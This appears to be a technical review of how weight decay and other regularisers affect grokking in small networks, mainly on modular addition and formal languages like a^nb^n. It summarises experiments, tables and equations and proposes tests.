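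Weight decay may have simplified the networks after they had learned an algorithm. In a Pizza network, extra circles formed early in training and helped with pairs of nearly opposite numbers. Removing such a circle after 600 epochs lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%, but at the end of training the network still reached 99.7% without its extra circles. Zhong and colleagues suggest that weight decay had pruned the extra circles' contribution, although they did not test this by training a network without weight decay.

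### The largest margin uses every frequency

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved the theorem that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan describe: networks of squaring units, trained on the whole table, get the widest lead for a fixed norm by using every frequency. The networks have no biases. If $\omega_i$ now stands for all the weights into and out of unit $i$, the norm in the theorem is

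$$\|\theta\|_{2,3} = \Big(\sum_i \|\omega_i\|_2^3\Big)^{1/3}.$$

This L2,3 norm suits units that square their input, because doubling all of a unit's weights multiplies its output by eight. Replacing one unit with two copies that each produce half the output leaves the L2,3 norm unchanged but raises the ordinary squared norm by 26%, so an L2 penalty on these networks would favour fewer, larger units.

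The proof covers networks with at least $4(p-1)$ hidden units, or eight for each of the $(p-1)/2$ frequencies.

Each unit in an optimal network uses only one frequency because its useful output is a product of three sets of weights. If a unit splits its squared norm equally between two frequencies, each set of weights shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt2$ at each frequency. The product at each frequency then falls to 35% of its original value, so the two together produce 71% of the original output.

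For the network as a whole, each frequency gives the correct answer the same average lead for a given norm, but using the frequencies together widens the lead over the closest wrong answer. Modulo 5, one frequency at full strength gives a smallest lead of 0.69, while both frequencies at half strength give a lead of 1.25 over every wrong answer. The same happens for larger primes, since using all the frequencies equally gives every wrong answer the same score.

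The result concerns global minima. Wei and colleagues proved earlier that as the penalty approaches zero, the global minimum of the penalised cross-entropy approaches the largest possible margin for its norm. Their theorem does not guarantee that training reaches that minimum. But in Morwani and colleagues' experiments modulo 71, gradient descent with a small L2,3 penalty came close to the largest margin and used all the frequencies.

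### Why the norm optimum is not the shortest description

Three exact solutions to addition modulo 113 show how differently norm and description length can rank networks. One uses all 56 frequencies, one uses a single frequency, and the third is a lookup table that Morwani and colleagues built with two units for each cell. Scaling the three networks so that their smallest leads are equal gives the following comparison, with both norms relative to the first network:

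| Solution | Hidden units | Non-zero weights | L2,3 norm | Ordinary weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frequencies | 448 | about 152,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Lookup table | 25,538 | about 77,000 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| One frequency | 8 | about 2,700 | 8.7 | 4.4 |

The network with one frequency has by far the fewest weights to describe, but its norm is the largest, because it has to make all its scores hundreds of times larger to match the lead of the network with all frequencies. A norm penalty counts this scaling heavily, but it adds few bits to the description. If the code stores a common scale factor separately, even a factor of 13,000 takes only about 14 bits.

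The ranking by description length applies to codes that list each weight separately. A short loop could generate the weights for every frequency, so the all-frequency network need not have high Kolmogorov complexity. A trained network would usually take longer to describe than this ideal version because the starting angles of its waves can vary from unit to unit.

The preference for many frequencies also appeared under ordinary weight decay, when Morwani and colleagues trained a one-layer ReLU network with an L2 penalty. Its units were spread almost evenly over the frequencies. Doubling all of a ReLU unit's weights multiplies its output by four, so the L2 norm plays the same role for ReLU units as the L2,3 norm does for squaring units. A typical unit had about 90% of its strength at one frequency, slightly less than the theorem predicts for squaring units.

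Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five frequencies, although it also trained with weight decay. Its depth may be part of the reason, because an L2 penalty on several matrices multiplied together favours a product of low rank, which here would mean fewer frequencies. The transformer also trained on a smaller share of the table, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of depth.

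### When weight decay picks the simpler rule

Weight decay favours the shorter rule when the extra parts of a longer one add nothing to the fit. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) constructs a family of networks for which this is easy to calculate. The inputs are lists of 1s and -1s, and the correct output is the product of the first two. Every network in the family computes this product exactly, but they differ in $C$, the number of inputs they check. Each has one ReLU unit for every pattern of those $C$ inputs, so a network that checks four inputs uses extra units to check two that do not affect the output.

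| Inputs checked ($C$) | Hidden units | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 224 |

(The squared norms are for the scale $r = 1$ in Harwani's construction.)

All three networks generalise perfectly, but the one that ignores the irrelevant inputs has the smallest norm. With ten inputs, a network that memorises each example with its own unit needs a squared norm of 92 per example. In modular addition, by contrast, extra frequencies help the fit because they raise the network's confidence in the right answers. Weight decay can therefore remove irrelevant inputs in one task while keeping redundant frequencies in another.

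The calculation compares hand-built networks and does not show that training finds the one with the smallest norm. It also does not rule out that another network computes the product with an even smaller norm.

### Sharp minima that generalise

Harwani built these networks to test a rival explanation, that networks generalise because training finds flat minima. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. In Harwani's construction, the memorising and generalising networks have exactly the same average curvature at the same scale $r$, so the norm can distinguish them but this kind of flatness cannot.

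To test the idea in training, Harwani used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights around which the loss stays low. Harwani trained transformers with one or two layers on 30% of the data for addition modulo 97 or 113.

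| Training method | Runs that reached 99% held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 of 20 |
| SAM without weight decay | 0 of 180 |
| Weight decay, with or without SAM | 99% of 200 |

The runs with SAM alone usually ended at flatter minima than those with weight decay. For one-layer networks trained on arithmetic modulo 113, the largest curvature averaged 0.055 with weight decay alone and at most about 0.002 with SAM alone. Networks trained with both generalised in as little as a quarter of the epochs needed with weight decay alone, but SAM computes two gradients per step, so the speedup in computation is about half as large.

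The flat minima reveal less about the solutions than the comparison suggests. Under cross-entropy, enlarging the scores is enough to make the loss flatter. Modulo 113, if the right answer's score goes from 10 to 20 above every other score, the curvature of the loss with respect to that score falls by a factor of about 20,000. Networks trained without weight decay can therefore have flat minima because they are extremely confident. They may also have stopped learning because of softmax collapse, in which case SAM had little chance to help. The experiment still shows that low curvature on the training data is not enough for generalisation.

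The two-layer networks are weaker evidence that sharper minima can generalise than the one-layer networks, which kept their accuracy. With weight decay alone, nine of ten two-layer networks passed 99% held-out accuracy at some point, but final accuracy averaged only 88% modulo 113 and 82% modulo 97. Many had probably not settled at a generalising solution, since final curvature was in the tens of thousands.

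### One training set, two correct rules

In ordinary modular addition, there is only one correct way to complete the table. To train networks on data that fit two different rules, researchers used groups, which are sets with an operation for combining any two elements, such as numbers under addition modulo 5. They lined up the tables of two groups of the same size and trained only on the cells where the tables agreed. Either rule fit every training example, so a network's answers on the remaining cells showed which one it had learned.

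The largest experiment used two groups of 24 elements, $S_4$ (the permutations of four objects) and $A_4\times\mathbb{Z}_2$ (the 12 even permutations combined with a separate two-way switch). Of 10,000 networks, 6.5% learned $S_4$, 0.5% learned $A_4\times\mathbb{Z}_2$ and 93% learned neither rule completely. With two groups of 120 elements, about 4 of 100 networks learned one rule, about 6 learned the other and the rest learned neither. These 100 networks differed only in their starting weights and their training had no other source of randomness, so the starting weights determined which rule, if either, each network learned.

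The networks could generalise within the cells that the two tables shared. When they trained on a random 60% of the shared cells of the larger pair, they always learned the rest. They had difficulty extending the pattern to cells where the two rules gave different results.

To see whether networks preferred the simpler rule, the researchers measured the weight norm and the local learning coefficient, which reflects how many nearby weight settings fit the data about equally well. The volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's loss shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^c$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks, and the exponent $c$ is the local learning coefficient. A small $c$ means that many nearby settings fit. For one weight $\theta$ with a loss of $\theta^2$, the values with loss at most $\epsilon$ form a range of width $2\sqrt\epsilon$, so $c = 1/2$. With a loss of $\theta^4$,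 the range is wider for small $\epsilon$ and $c = 1/4$. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $c$.

The coefficient therefore roughly measures how precisely one has to specify the weights, so it is closer to description length than the norm is. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes the norm but not the coefficient.

Networks that learned $S_4$ tended to have a lower norm, coefficient and training loss. Those that learned $A_4\times\mathbb{Z}_2$ tended to have a higher coefficient and training loss, though still lower than most networks that learned neither. This fits the idea that training favours rules that are simple for the network to represent, but the three measures moved together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered. Many networks that learned neither rule also had a low coefficient and a low training loss. They may have found another simple pattern that fits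 the shared cells.

For another pair, with 96 elements, the networks always learned the commutative group, in which the order in which elements are combined does not matter. That rule seems simpler, but the researchers found no measure of a group's complexity that consistently predicted which rule networks would learn.

They also took networks that had learned one rule of the 120-element pair from ordinary data and continued training them on the shared cells alone. Only 7% partly lost the first rule, and 8% partly lost the other. Networks that had learned either rule therefore usually kept it, even though few networks learned either one when trained on the shared cells from a random start.

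Architecture can strongly affect which rule a network learns when several fit the training data. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* describes a task in which a network can learn either a counting rule or a hierarchical rule. With brackets, for example, a counting rule might accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a hierarchical rule would also require correct nesting. LSTMs consistently learned the hierarchical rule, whereas transformers learned different rules depending on their training settings and random seeds. This comparison does not isolate the effect of weight decay.

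### The learning rule can change the solution at almost the same norm

Networks that learn the same algorithm can use different numbers of units to carry it out, depending on the training method. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network on addition modulo 31 with Adam and coupled weight decay. They also trained a version with what they called credit equalisation, which rescales the gradients of the units in the first hidden layer to the same size while keeping their directions.

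To count how many units a network was using, they took the norm $a_j$ of each unit's outgoing weights and computed

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

If four units have norms of 1, 1, 0 and 0, for instance, the effective number is 2.

| | Ordinary gradients | Equalised gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Effective units, out of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Weight norm of the network | 26.10 | 26.65 |
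| Average lead on training examples | 5.02 | 5.15 |
| Held-out accuracy | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Units that could go before accuracy fell below 90% | 191 | 160 |

The two versions have almost the same norm and lead, but one spreads its computation over far more units. The more concentrated version also tolerates heavier pruning, which suggests it has a shorter description.

The difference arises because coupled decay under Adam is strongest on weights with small gradients, so units that receive little gradient shrink until they are nearly unused. Equalising the gradients makes decay about equally strong for every unit. Sager and colleagues obtained the same spread by rescaling each unit's decay without changing the gradients, which is good evidence for this explanation.

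Their tests indicate that both versions use the Fourier solution rather than the Pizza solution. A sum of waves in $a+b-c$, fitted to the network's scores, classified every held-out pair correctly. But the fit explained only 57% of the variation in scores for ordinary training and 42% for equalised training, so the networks also did much that the idealised algorithm does not describe.

When a network that had already generalised was switched to equalised gradients, its computation spread over more than 95% of the layer within 300 epochs, while held-out accuracy stayed above 98%. The network could therefore move between very different versions of the solution without losing the rule. The strength of the decay made much less difference. When Sager and colleagues varied the learning rate and weight decay in ordinary training, the effective share of units stayed between 53% and 63%.

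The learning rule can also determine whether the network generalises at all. Sager and colleagues tried feedback alignment, which sends errors backwards through fixed random weights instead of the network's own weights. The network fitted its training data, but its held-out accuracy was near zero after 15,000 epochs. Weight decay can favour a generalising solution over memorisation, but the training signal still has to lead the network to one. When several solutions generalise, the training signal can also matter more than the strength of the decay in determining which one the network finds.

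## Which features of the training setup explain the cases where weight decay works?

In modular arithmetic, weight decay leads to generalisation when it acts for long enough without stopping the network from fitting its training data. How long it needs depends mainly on the learning rate multiplied by the decay strength. The activation function, the starting weights and the optimiser also affect this time and how strong the decay can be. These settings may also explain part of weight decay's failure on formal languages, where researchers used much stronger penalties, but the two tasks differ in what an exact solution requires.

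### Four outcomes in 7,560 runs

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, mapped the limits by training 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23. Each network had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units and started from the same weights. The runs combined 84 learning rates with 90 strengths of coupled decay, and each lasted 24,000 steps of plain gradient descent on all 368 training cells. Pracher and colleagues sorted the runs into four outcomes, using 90% accuracy as the threshold:

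| Outcome | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy at the end | Example: learning rate | Example: decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting | Never above 90% | Any | 28.7 | 0.00019 |
| Memorisation | Above 90% at the end | Below 90% | 0.87 | 0.000033 |
| Grokking | Above 90% at the end | Above 90% | 2.36 | 0.00012 |
| Forgetting | Above 90% at some point, below it at the end | Any | 1.43 | 0.0012 |

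(The learning rates are large because the loss is an average over 8,464 output values, which makes the gradients small.)

The boundary between memorisation and grokking was where the learning rate times the weight decay was about 0.00011. Over 24,000 steps, this product adds up to a total of 2.6, enough for decay alone to shrink every weight to about 7% of its starting size. The grokking run in the table passed 90% held-out accuracy at step 8,300, when its total was 2.3. The memorising run's total was only 0.7 when training ended. At that rate it would have needed about 90,000 steps to reach 2.6, so it may not have trained for long enough to grok.

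Too much decay causes a different failure. According to the curves Pracher and colleagues fitted to their map, networks could no longer generalise when decay was above about 0.0007, and could not keep fitting the training data when it was above about 0.0008. In the forgetting run, training accuracy peaked at 95% and ended at 20%. Learning rates above about 19 made training unstable even with little decay.

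A further 1,890 runs with a small transformer gave a similar map, and the delay was again inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and decay. But these networks passed 80% held-out accuracy at a median total shrinkage of only 0.92, so no single amount of shrinkage produces generalisation in every setup.

### Why decay has both a lower and an upper limit

Pracher and colleagues trained with squared error, which lets them calculate how far decay keeps the outputs from their targets. Take one component of the target, such as one frequency of the Fourier solution, and let $\Lambda$ measure how strongly small changes in the weights can move the output along it. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, the output settles at a fraction

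$$\frac{\Lambda}{\Lambda+2\lambda}$$

of that component, where $\lambda$ is the decay in units that match the loss. If $\Lambda = 8\lambda$, for example, the output reaches 80% of its target. This is enough for the right answer to have the highest score, but the remaining error still produces a gradient. That gradient can strengthen the Fourier features long after training accuracy has levelled off, while decay weakens them:

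$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt} = 2\lambda\left(\frac{ay}{\Lambda+2\lambda}-\Lambda\right).$$

Here $y$ is the size of the target component and $a$ measures how strongly the error builds up the feature. Since $\lambda$ multiplies the whole right-hand side, weak decay slows the change. Strong decay speeds it up but lowers the value of $\Lambda$ at which growth and shrinkage balance. If that value is too low for the network to get held-out cells right, training for longer will not help.

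The sweep supports the predicted shape of the boundaries better than it supports this mechanism. Pracher and colleagues chose the constants in the equation to fit the map, and the fitted values imply that $\Lambda$ has to grow by only 0.03% before the network generalises. They treat these values as effective quantities, not measurements. They also acknowledge that linear models whose features never change can show the same inverse relation between decay and delay, so the timing alone does not show that decay is building better features.

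### How narrow is the useful range?

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) argue that weight decay works only within a narrow range. They trained networks on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, or 1,882 cells, for up to 400,000 steps. One set of runs used gradient descent with momentum to train a four-layer feed-forward network with GELU units (a smooth variant of ReLU). Each row below covers three random starts, and the delay is the number of steps between reaching 99% training accuracy and 99% held-out accuracy.

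| Decay | Networks that generalised | Mean delay | Delay × decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

The last column hardly changes, which suggests that networks with decay below the range failed mostly because training ended too soon. If the pattern continued, a network with a decay of 0.00001 would need about two million steps, five times as many as Manir and Rupa allowed. At the upper end, by contrast, networks with a decay of 0.002, only twice the best value, did not even fit their training data within 60,000 steps.

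The range of decay values that worked was much wider for a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW. No network generalised with a decay of 0.01, but all did at every tested value from 0.1 to 5. Manir and Rupa chose 5 as the best value because its mean delay over three starts was 24,000 steps. When they repeated the test with five starts, the mean was 50,800, the same as they had found with a decay of 1. The sweep therefore does not establish a best value for the transformer or an upper limit on the values that work.

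Manir and Rupa also conclude that the transformer needs 5,000 times more decay than the feed-forward network. But the two optimisers apply decay differently, so it is fairer to compare how much the weights shrink per step. With a momentum of 0.9, a learning rate of 0.03 and a decay of 0.001, the feed-forward network's weights shrink by about 0.03% per step in the long run. With AdamW, a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 5, the transformer's weights shrink by 0.5% per step, about 17 times as much.

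### A shared weight norm at the transition

In a separate experiment, Manir and Rupa trained one network in each of six setups and recorded its root-mean-square weight when it generalised. The five networks of width 512 started with values between 0.12 and 0.21 and generalised at an average of 0.022. The sixth, half as wide, generalised at 0.070. They conclude that a network of a given width generalises once its norm falls below a threshold, and that the other settings only determine how quickly the norm reaches it.

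The values for the five networks agree less closely than they appear to, since the largest (0.025) is about 1.6 times the smallest (0.016). In Truong and colleagues' experiments with a smaller network whose norm was held fixed, setting the norm higher by only 10% of its critical value about doubled the delay.

Manir and Rupa's main example compares a ReLU network with a GELU network that had twice the weight decay. The ReLU network generalised after 180,000 steps, at a weight norm of 0.0219, and the GELU network after 26,000 steps, at 0.0225. With equal decay, the GELU network took 54,000 steps, which reduces the difference from sevenfold to about threefold. Decay alone would have shrunk the ReLU network's weights to a norm of 0.0219 in roughly 15,000 steps, so the gradient from the data must have counteracted the decay for most of the run. If the norm had levelled off long before the network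 generalised, the similar norms would not be evidence of a threshold.

### Which units survive

A different kind of threshold applies to individual units. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, analysed the early training of a two-layer network on modular addition, when all its weights are small. Each hidden unit has one set of weights for each of the two inputs and one for the outputs. At any given frequency, each set grows in proportion to the product of the other two, while decay shrinks it in proportion to its own size. If all three have the same strength $x$ and their waves line up, then

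$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Cx^2-\lambda x,$$

where $C$ is a positive constant. The frequency grows if $x$ starts above $\lambda/C$ and dies out if it starts below. Doubling the decay therefore doubles the strength that a frequency needs at the start. Growth also speeds up as $x$ increases, so the frequency with the best start in each unit tends to outgrow the rest.

In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, which used modulus 113, most units shrank towards zero and the few that grew were concentrated on a single frequency. They also tested the approximation on a network with 50 hidden units, trained on addition modulo 7. About half of the units developed a dominant frequency, and the approximation correctly predicted that frequency for 93% of them. The approximation covers only the start of training, so it explains which Fourier units appear but not how the network later replaces a memorising solution.

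The main experiments also made memorisation compete directly with the rule. Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of the table but gave 10% of the training cells random answers. They used Adam with coupled decay:

| Decay | Training cells with correct answers | Training cells with random answers | Held-out cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learned | Memorised | About 0% correct |
| 0.0001 | Learned | Almost all memorised | Almost 100% correct |
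| 0.0005 | Learned | Ignored | Generalised well |
| 0.001 | Not learned | Not learned | Not learned |

With a decay of 0.0001, the network learned both the rule and about a thousand exceptions to it, but with five times as much decay it kept only the rule. This fits the efficiency account, because each exception needs extra weight.

The result without decay also shows that a large training fraction does not guarantee generalisation. Hwang and Park's network did generalise from the same fraction without decay, perhaps because all its training answers were correct. When the answers are correct, the training fraction matters mainly because it determines whether the dataset is above the critical size, below which memorising the answers takes a smaller weight norm than learning the rule. Pracher and colleagues kept the fraction fixed, as did Manir and Rupa, so their sweeps do not show how the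 fraction interacts with the strength of the decay.

### Starting weights and activation functions

Wang and colleagues varied the standard deviation of the starting weights from about 0.5 to 0.0005. With a suitable decay, networks with smaller starting weights needed less training. *Omnigrok* attributes a similar effect to small weights making it hard for a network to memorise. The growth equation above seems to predict the opposite, because smaller weights are less likely to start above $\lambda/C$. But the equation describes plain gradient descent on the full table, while the experiments used Adam and a sample that included wrong answers.

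The activation function matters because the Fourier solution has to multiply information from the two inputs. A unit that squares the sum of its inputs does this, since $(u+v)^2$ contains $2uv$. GELU has a squared term near zero, but tanh does not, because $\tanh x = x - x^3/3 + \dots$. In Wang and colleagues' two-layer network, which had no biases, tanh units gave very poor held-out accuracy. ReLU and squaring units generalised well with suitable weight decay, and linear units hardly learned even the training data.

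The best activation function also depends on the decay. Manir and Rupa trained four-layer networks from five random starts in two setups:

| Activation | Decay 0.002, learning rate 0.01, width 256 | Decay 0.0005, learning rate 0.03, width 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, mean delay 45,600 |
| ReLU | 2 of 5, mean delay 266,000 | 5 of 5, mean delay 196,800 |
| Tanh | 3 of 5, mean delay 242,667 | 2 of 5, mean delay 188,000 |

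GELU was the worst activation function in the first setup and the best in the second. Depth also matters, since two-layer GELU networks generalised in four of five runs with the first setup's settings. Some tanh networks generalised here, perhaps because their units had biases. A bias shifts a tanh unit's input away from zero, to a point where the function's Taylor expansion has a squared term.

### Why AdamW may limit the largest weight instead of the L2 norm

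Wang and colleagues needed about 1,000 times more decay with AdamW than with coupled Adam to get similar results. Coupled Adam divides the decay by the typical size of a weight's gradient, so typical gradients of about 0.001 would explain the difference. But the two methods can also favour different solutions, and a small linear model shows why.

Suppose there are 100 training examples, each with a target of 1. Each example has two active inputs, a private one and one shared by all the examples. Each private input has weight $w$, and the shared input has weight $b$, so the model fits the data whenever $w+b=1$. It purely memorises the examples if $w=1$ and $b=0$, and learns the general rule if $w=0$ and $b=1$. On a new example, whose private input has a weight of zero, the model predicts $b$.

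Among the solutions, the squared L2 norm $100w^2+b^2$ is smallest when $b = 100/101$, or about 0.99, so an L2 penalty almost recovers the rule. The solution with the smallest $L_\infty$ norm, which is the size of the largest weight, is $w=b=0.5$, halfway between memorising and the rule.

AdamW with full batches and a small decay ends at the second solution. The gradient for the shared weight is always 100 times the gradient for a private weight, because all 100 examples contribute to it. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, which cancels this factor, so the data move all the weights by the same amount. Only the decay affects the difference between them:

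$$w_{t+1}-b_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)(w_t-b_t).$$

The difference shrinks to zero, leaving $w=b=0.5$. Loshchilov and Hutter's formula for a fixed rescaling, $\sum_i s_i\theta_i^2$, gives the same answer, because the shared weight's factor $s_i$ is 100 times larger than the others.

More generally, Adam's average step for any weight is at most about $\eta$ in the long run, and decoupled decay shrinks the weight by $\eta\lambda|\theta_i|$ per step. The step and the decay can balance only if $|\theta_i|$ is no larger than about $1/\lambda$. AdamW therefore limits each weight separately, whereas an L2 penalty limits the sum of their squares. Adam with an L2 penalty in the loss can converge only where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, so in the linear model it favours $b\approx0.99$.

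This may be why Wang and colleagues found that networks trained with coupled Adam were less affected by random answers than those trained with AdamW, as a memorised exception resembles a private weight. However, an $L_\infty$ preference does not prevent generalisation in modular addition, since Nanda and colleagues' transformer learned the Fourier solution with full-batch AdamW.

Smaller batches should favour the shared rule under AdamW. If each batch contains 10 of the 100 examples, a private input is active in only one batch in ten. The average gradient for its weight is then about 32% of the gradient's root-mean-square size, which Adam divides by. The shared weight still gets a steady gradient, so the balance moves to roughly $b=0.76$. This shift is in the same direction as the earlier prediction that small batches lead to lower rank under SGD. Pracher and colleagues and Manir and Rupa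 trained only on full batches, so their sweeps do not test the effect of batch size.

### Exempting attention weights from decay

Weight decay may be necessary only in some parts of a network. *Directions That Don't Drift* (Guerrero, 2026) tested this on a transformer's query and key weight matrices, which determine how much attention each position pays to the others. Guerrero forced the columns of these matrices to stay at right angles to each other and at length 1. Decay only shortens the columns, and the constraint immediately restores their length, so decay had no effect on them. All the other weights had an AdamW decay of 1.

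The networks trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 for 20,000 full-batch steps. Guerrero counted a network as having generalised once its held-out accuracy reached 95%, and ran five random starts for each combination of settings:

| Adam settings | Decay on all weights | Query and key weights exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 of 5, median step 4,985 | 4 of 5, median step 8,785 |
| Shorter gradient memory and a gradual start | 5 of 5, median step 2,230 | 2 of 5, median step 8,840 |

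Networks can therefore generalise without decay on their query and key weights, but they did so less reliably. Under the second settings, their average held-out accuracy over the last 5,000 steps was also lower, at 82% compared with 95%. Guerrero concludes that the norm that matters for grokking is that of the embeddings, feed-forward layers and output layer. That fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that the network represents numbers as cosines and sines in its embeddings. But the results do not show that decay on attention weights is irrelevant, since the networks without it did worse.

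It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the exemption, because the exempt weights had a fixed length and used a different optimiser, either of which could slow learning. Guerrero did one run that simply set the decay on the query and key weights to zero. It reached 95% held-out accuracy at step 2,500 and later collapsed to 1%. A single run shows little, because training accuracy repeatedly collapsed in the ordinary networks too, and two ordinary runs with the same settings and random seed ended at 61% and 97%. A better test would remove decay from one group of weights at a time and change nothing else, with many more random starts.

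### How modular addition differs from $a^nb^n$

None of these settings changes what a network must do to pass the test, and the two running tasks differ greatly in this respect:

| | Modular addition | $a^nb^n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | Finite, such as 9,409 pairs modulo 97 | Infinite |
| Test inputs | Held-out entries from the same table | Strings longer than any in training |
| Correct output | The right answer has the highest score | Every next symbol has exactly the right probability |
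| Does an exact solution need saturated units? | No | Yes in an LSTM, but not in a network with a ReLU counter |

According to Pracher and colleagues' formula, the outputs of a network trained with weight decay always fall short of their target values, so the network would fail even modular addition if the test required exact matches.

The experiments on the two tasks also differ in penalty strength. In modular addition, Wang and colleagues' network could not learn with a coupled decay of 0.001, and Manir and Rupa's feed-forward network could not fit its data with 0.002. The gradient-descent experiments on formal languages used 0.1 or more, which is at least 50 times higher, although these values are not strictly comparable across networks and loss functions. The gradient-descent failures on formal languages may therefore partly be of the same kind as the "no fitting" and "forgetting" outcomes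 of the modulo-23 sweep.

### A hypothesis and how to test it

One hypothesis that fits most of the evidence is that weight decay leads to the exact rule under two conditions. The network must be able to express the rule with smaller weights than it needs to memorise the training data, and the test inputs must come from the same closed set as the training examples. This is an inference from separate experiments that differ in task, architecture, optimiser and penalty strength.

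Mingard's parity experiments support the first condition, that the rule can be implemented with a small norm. The inputs were a closed set, but the norm penalty still stopped helping once the rule needed a large norm. Counting in an LSTM fails this condition because it needs saturated gates, which require large weights. It also fails the second condition, that the inputs form a closed set, because the test strings are longer than the training strings.

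Other results fit less well. Abudy and colleagues' golden network for $a^nb^n$ had a small norm and no saturated gates, yet a search under L2 still replaced it with an overfitted network. On balanced brackets, an L2 penalty made predictions worse even on strings within the training range. These failures would have to be due to the need for exact probabilities or the strength of the penalty.

Several experiments could separate the explanations:

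- **Weaker penalties on $a^nb^n$.** Train LSTMs and ReLU counters with both kinds of decay, at strengths from a hundred-millionth to a tenth, and record the first string that each network miscounts. If some weak penalty makes them count much further than no penalty does, the earlier failures came from the strength of the penalty and the hypothesis is wrong about LSTMs.
- **A closed version of $a^nb^n$.** Limit $n$ to 50 and hold out some of the values below 50. The hypothesis predicts that decay can help on the held-out values but not on strings with $n$ above 50.
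- **An open version of addition.** Train networks to add numbers digit by digit, and test them on both new sums of the same length and longer sums. Decay should help more with the first than with the second.
- **Modular addition with exact probabilities.** Give a random answer 30% of the time, drawn afresh whenever a cell appears, so that the correct output is a probability distribution. Under decay, the right answer should still score highest while its probability drifts away from the correct value.
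- **Decay on everything except the gates.** Exempt an LSTM's gate weights from decay and change nothing else. If the loss of saturation is what ruins counting, the network should count further than one with decay on all its weights.

### Do these results apply to large models?

There is little evidence that findings about weight decay on algorithmic tasks carry over to training large language models. One *Omnigrok* author said it would be surprising if the paper's result on speeding up generalisation by limiting the weight norm had much relevance there, but added that they had not thought much about the question.

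The main reason for doubt is how often a network sees the same examples. In the fastest of Manir and Rupa's feed-forward runs, the network saw every training cell more than 20,000 times. Developers usually train large language models on each piece of text only once or a few times, so these models have much less opportunity to memorise the whole training set and then replace the memorised answers with a rule. Apte uses a similar point to argue that language models are unlikely to overfit.

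Weight decay seems to act fast enough to affect language models. With a decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0003, for example, AdamW's weight decay alone would shrink a weight to 37% of its size in about 33,000 steps, and many large training runs last longer than that. But language models also contain normalisation layers, and shrinking the weights that feed into them mostly changes the effective learning rate instead of the function. A weight decay setting that works on modular addition is therefore a poor guide to the best setting for a language model, and failures on $a^nb^n$ are equally weak evidence that weight decay harms language models.

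## Do other regularisers select simpler solutions?

Some other regularisers produce networks that take fewer bits to describe than networks trained with weight decay alone, but nobody has yet shown that any of them beats well-tuned weight decay at learning exact rules. The penalty with the strongest theoretical guarantee is very hard to minimise, and the easier ones target only some kinds of complexity, such as high rank.

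### Counting the bits in a trained network

A trained network's weights contain a lot of noise left over from the random start, so the size of the compressed weight file reveals little about what the network has learned. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, get round this by simplifying the weights as far as the loss allows before they compress them:

1. They replace each weight matrix with one of lower rank, keeping only its largest singular values. A 128-by-512 matrix has 65,536 entries, but at rank 10 it takes only 6,400 numbers to describe.
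2. They round every number to the nearest multiple of a bin size. With a bin size of 0.25, the weights 0.512, 0.497, -0.249 and 0.003 become 0.5, 0.5, -0.25 and 0.
3. They measure the training loss again and reject the simplified network if the loss has changed by more than a set tolerance.
4. They compress the accepted weights with bzip2, a standard file compressor, and count the bits.

A search program tries many combinations of rank and bin size and keeps the smallest file. The file and its decompressor form a program that prints the simplified weights, so the file size plus the fixed length of the decompressor is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of those weights. DeMoss and colleagues report files 30–40 times smaller than those from simpler approaches. When they compressed the raw weights instead, the file size hardly changed during training.

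The tolerance in their main results is 1. If the loss is the usual average cross-entropy, simplification can lower the typical probability the network assigns to the right answer from nearly 100% to about 37%. Random guessing among 113 answers has a loss of 4.73, however, so the simplified network must still keep most of the original's fit. A larger tolerance gave smaller files, but file size changed over training in the same way.

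This count avoids a fault of the weight norm, which can differ greatly between two networks that are both very simple to describe. DeMoss and colleagues compare a network whose weights all equal 10 with one whose weights all equal 1. The first has a squared norm 100 times larger.

### Complexity rises, then falls

DeMoss and colleagues tracked the count in small transformers learning addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, with 20% or 30% of each table as training data. In the regularised networks, the count rose as they memorised the training examples, peaked, and then fell as they generalised. Without regularisation, the count rose and stayed high, and the networks never generalised.

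We would expect this fall if a short rule replaced a memorised table, as in Varma and colleagues' account based on weight norm. It does not show that lower complexity causes generalisation, because measuring complexity does not change the network. The unregularised runs are also ambiguous, because Prieto and colleagues found that rounding errors can stop such networks from learning. A network that had stopped learning would keep its high measured complexity for that reason alone.

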